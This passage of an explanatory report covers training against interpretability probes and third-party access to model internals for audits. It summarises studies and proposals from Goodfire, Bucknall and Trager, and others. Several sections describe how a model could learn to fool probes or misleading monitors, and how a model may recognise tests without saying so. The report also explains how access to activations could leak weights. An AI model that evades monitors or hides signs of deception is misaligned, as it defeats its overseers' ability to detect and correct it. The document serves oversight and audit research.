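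In its February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire accepts that a model will learn to fool a probe if training sends gradients straight through it. Its "intentional design" programme aims to work out what each example would teach and then select what the model learns, without "fighting backprop", the procedure that calculates the gradients. When training against hallucinations, Goodfire calculates the reward by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so the trained model can't raise its reward by rearranging its own activations. Prasad and colleagues found that the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the copy.

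The frozen copy blocks the trick in the lie-detector example, but the model can still learn to write text that misleads the copy, perhaps by stating a false correction confidently. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training could produce evasion. The frozen copy also doesn't help with the other methods. After steering during training, Grant and colleagues' model had a lower component along the evil direction than the original model, but it still had an evil score of about 33. A monitor that read this direction with the original threshold would probably underestimate the remaining problem.

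To keep an independent check, Goodfire proposes using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, would guide training, and slower ones, such as research agents, would examine the finished model. Goodfire acknowledges that this is hypothetical and that the tools may share assumptions and so fail together. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the question of whether selecting parts of the gradient avoids the old problem but does not answer it.

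Wehner and Fritz ran a small version of the proposed split. They used DPO to make Gemma 3 1B less toxic, choosing the preferred answers with either an ordinary text classifier or probes. Afterwards they tested probes that had played no part in training, and new probes trained on the finished model. The last two columns give the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random toxic answer above a random harmless one:

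| What chose the preferred answers | Toxic answers | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity was 23% before training. The other probes still worked after training on probe scores, and they performed better than after training with the classifier. But the probes in this experiment only selected text before training, so no gradient passed through them. In a separate experiment, Wehner and Fritz sent gradients through the probes. The AUC of the training probes was then slightly lower than after ordinary fine-tuning (0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974). New probes still reached an AUC of at least 0.957.

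These results only slightly favour Goodfire's side. Each comes from a single run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so 11% and 14% differ by three answers. The held-out probes were also the same kind of tool as the training probes. Above all, toxicity is visible in the text, while the critics worry most about deception, where the output may look the same whether training removed the behaviour or only the signal.

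## Who can use these interfaces, and on what terms

An outsider needs access to a model's internals to tell whether training removed a deception or only the signal that reveals it, and whoever holds the weights decides who gets that access. Customers of a closed model can change the prompt, and some providers let them fine-tune a copy, but only the provider can read or steer the activations. With an open-weight model such as Llama, anyone who has the hardware can do all of these things.

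### Levels of access

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts what researchers do with a model into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and using background information such as the training data. *Structured access* means giving outsiders controlled use of a model, usually through an API, with no more access than their work needs. In the table below, each level of access includes all the levels above it.

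| Access | What a user can do | What an outside auditor can check | What the provider can do and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompt the model and filter its answers | Behaviour on the inputs the auditor tries | Log and block requests, replace the model |
| Output probabilities | Set decision thresholds | How likely a rare answer is | Limit how many probabilities it returns |
| Activations, read-only | Run probes and other decoders | Whether the model represents something its answers leave out | Choose which layers users can read, and log what they take |
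| Activations, editable | Steer and patch | What causes a behaviour | Log, limit or refuse each edit |
| Full weights | Edit weights, fine-tune freely, keep the copy | All of the above, at any time and without the provider's help | Almost nothing once someone has a copy |

Output probabilities already make a large difference to an auditor. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who sees only text needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With probabilities, the auditor can run that answer through the model once and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to calculate how likely it is. This works only for the exact wording the auditor supplies, and the same answer can be worded in many ways.

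A provider doesn't have to grant the levels in this order. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can switch off part of a model and observe the effect without seeing its activations, or train a probe on activations without viewing them. The provider can run the researcher's code on its own server and return only a score. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets auditors run any process on a model but not copy its weights.

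The usual labels for levels of access are imprecise. "Black-box" means text only, "white-box" means full access, and "grey-box" covers everything between. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues' table puts it with de facto white-box access. An audit report should therefore list the actual permissions.

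*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides evidence about the specific system and works with any system design. It also calls the results of such audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, which is too strong because the results hold only for the inputs tested. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, as the natural language autoencoder's descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. But those descriptions contain many errors, so access to internals can supplement behavioural tests but not replace them.

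The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that includes. Charnock and colleagues interpret the Code's "best practice" as black-box access, "the state of the art" as grey-box access, and "more innovative" processes as white-box access. If they are right, a company could meet the Code's lowest standard without giving evaluators access to a model's activations.

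Under the Code, at least 20 business days is also appropriate for most evaluations, but external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week. Access to internals is much less useful with so little time, because evaluators first have to collect examples, train probes and check them.

### Why providers keep internals closed

One reason is theft. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximate the weights without much difficulty. For example, a linear layer with two inputs computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. If the inputs (1, 1) give 5 and (1, 2) give 8, then $w_2 = 3$ and $w_1 = 2$. A layer with 4,096 inputs requires 4,096 independent readings, which is about the number of tokens in a 3,000-word text. Charnock and colleagues write that even output probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design.

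Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage commercial providers to adopt the design of NDIF, the shared research service, and consider it compatible with keeping weights secret. NDIF doesn't give users direct access to the stored weights, but it returns the activations they ask to save. That is harmless for open models, whose weights are already public. A company that wants to keep its weights secret would also have to limit how many activations each user can retrieve, and from which layers.

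Safety is another reason to restrict access, because a user can weaken a model's safeguards with the same access that its owner uses to correct it. An evaluation's findings are also sensitive, because a leaked list of weaknesses could help an attacker.

Providers also face serving costs, because hooks are awkward to use in fast serving engines and activations take up a lot of space. They need staff to set up accounts, write agreements and supervise evaluators. Bucknall and Trager think such costs will deter companies unless the outside research benefits them.

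Bucknall and Trager left reading and editing internals out of their proposed research API because internals are sensitive and the methods were immature. Internals are still just as sensitive, but the methods have become more mature since 2023. Anthropic, for instance, used internal readings to trace Claude's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the security risks with restricted APIs, on-site evaluations, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. Other industries already use many of these measures. The more ambitious technical options are less ready. For example, secure enclaves (protected computing environments) still require all parties to be online at the same time.

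### The research gap

Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and early 2023. Of the 25 on interpretability, 14 studied a model built by the researchers' own organisation, 9 used open models and 2 combined several kinds of access. None relied on an API alone. Of 12 researchers interviewed, seven said that access largely determined which projects they pursued, and all seven were academics.

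Open weights give researchers permission to study a model's internals, but not the hardware and engineering needed to work with a large one. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the MMLU score of the largest open model in each. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40%, where random guessing scores 25%. Much better open models were available for part of that time, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues partly attribute the low scores to hardware and engineering demands. They took the papers from a 2024 survey and had to estimate some scores from similar models, so the exact share is a poor guide to the present.

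Open-weight models still trail closed ones, by about four months according to a May 2026 estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. But the comparisons of steering with prompting and fine-tuning used models with 2 to 9 billion weights, far smaller than the best open models. For that kind of research, the cost of running large models is therefore a bigger obstacle than the secrecy of closed ones. Secrecy matters more to someone trying to explain a fault in a particular closed model, because an open model of similar ability may not have the same fault.

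### What happened to Ember

Ember's customers could access model internals only through Goodfire's servers. The service grew out of a preview in September 2024. According to Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, all the preview's features came from the residual stream at layer 19 of one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Goodfire launched Ember on 23 December 2024 and named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs among the early users.

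Before the launch, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered users' inputs and the model's outputs. Safety researchers could request access to the removed features, and the company evaluated their requests. But developers who want to detect malicious behaviour need the features associated with it. A narrower restriction would let customers read these features but not change them.

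In January 2025 Goodfire published the sparse autoencoders for Ember's two Llama models. In February 2026 it announced in a one-line notice on the preview's page that it had deprecated the demo interface and the API. The notice gives no reason. Two months later Goodfire released Silico, its tool for guiding training.

A customer who had used Ember to make a product tell pirate jokes would still have had the JSON file containing the edit, but no service to run it on. They could have tried to rebuild the edit from the published autoencoder and Llama's open weights, but they would have needed to match their features to the published ones and find a machine large enough for the model. Moving the edit to a different model would have been harder.

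Feature numbers are arbitrary. Swapping features 12 and 90 of an autoencoder, together with their encoder and decoder weights, leaves its reconstructions exactly the same, so training doesn't keep a concept at the same number in the next dictionary. Searching the new labels doesn't solve this, because Goodfire found that some features steered reliably while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Strengthening a behaviour normally took one feature, but suppressing it often took several, because the dictionary contained near-duplicates. The new dictionary may divide the same concept differently.

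Edit strengths also change when a new model comes with a new feature dictionary. Goodfire's preview scaled each edit by the feature's largest value in a sample of texts. If that value was 8, a setting of 0.5 meant a strength of 4. If the matching feature in the new dictionary has a largest value of 12, the same setting means a strength of 6, and the customer can't tell in advance whether the new model needs 4, 6 or something else.

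Test results from an old model don't apply to a new one, since they measured the side effects of a different edit on a different model. Even an update that keeps the model's name can change its activations. Charnock and colleagues mention that a model may change so much between evaluation and release that the version evaluators tested is too different from the final product. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback and later learned that the model had received no such training. They recommend that providers keep old versions available and make clear which version a user is working with.

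A LoRA file depends just as much on one set of weights. A prompt also needs new tests when the model changes, but it still runs on the new model, and a person can read and adapt it. A company that depends on an internal edit should keep its own copy of the weights, the dictionary and the tests. If it can't, it needs a contract that requires the provider to keep that version running for as long as the product uses it.

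### Rules for access

Providers can reduce the risk of misuse by restricting what users do, choosing the users, keeping logs or testing every edit.

Read-only access prevents users from changing the model's behaviour, but it doesn't protect the weights if users can export enough activations. It also rules out the interventions needed to establish cause and effect. Returning only the score of an approved probe protects the weights better, but users can then learn only what that probe detects.

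Vetting lets a company offer some people edits that would be too risky to offer everyone. Bucknall and Trager propose "differentiated access", in which researchers get more sensitive access as they establish trust, perhaps by signing confidentiality agreements. A board independent of the company's research could decide on each project. Choosing people fairly is difficult, since a company has little reason to admit its harshest critics. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge this and suggest that an independent organisation might handle access instead.

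Logs are useful after something has gone wrong. For a simple steering edit, a record of the model version, layer, tokens, vector and strength is enough to repeat the edit exactly. A log also discourages misuse by people who expect someone to read it, but it doesn't stop an edit from running.

Tests after every edit are the best protection against accidental damage, which a well-meaning customer can easily overlook. Each test needs enough requests to distinguish a real change from chance. If an edit raises the share of harmful requests that a model answers from 2% to 5%, a test of 100 requests would show an increase from 2 answers to 5, which could easily be chance. An increase from 10 to 25 on a test of 500 requests probably isn't. The provider should run these tests on requests the customer hasn't seen, because a customer who knows them could choose an edit that passes.

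For a hosted model, it makes sense to offer most users only the scores of approved probes, and to let only vetted users make edits, with logs and automatic tests. A company that publishes its weights can't enforce any of these rules after the release, so it has to test the model beforehand, and the tests should cover modified versions as well as the original. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for evaluating such models, because users will be able to modify them.
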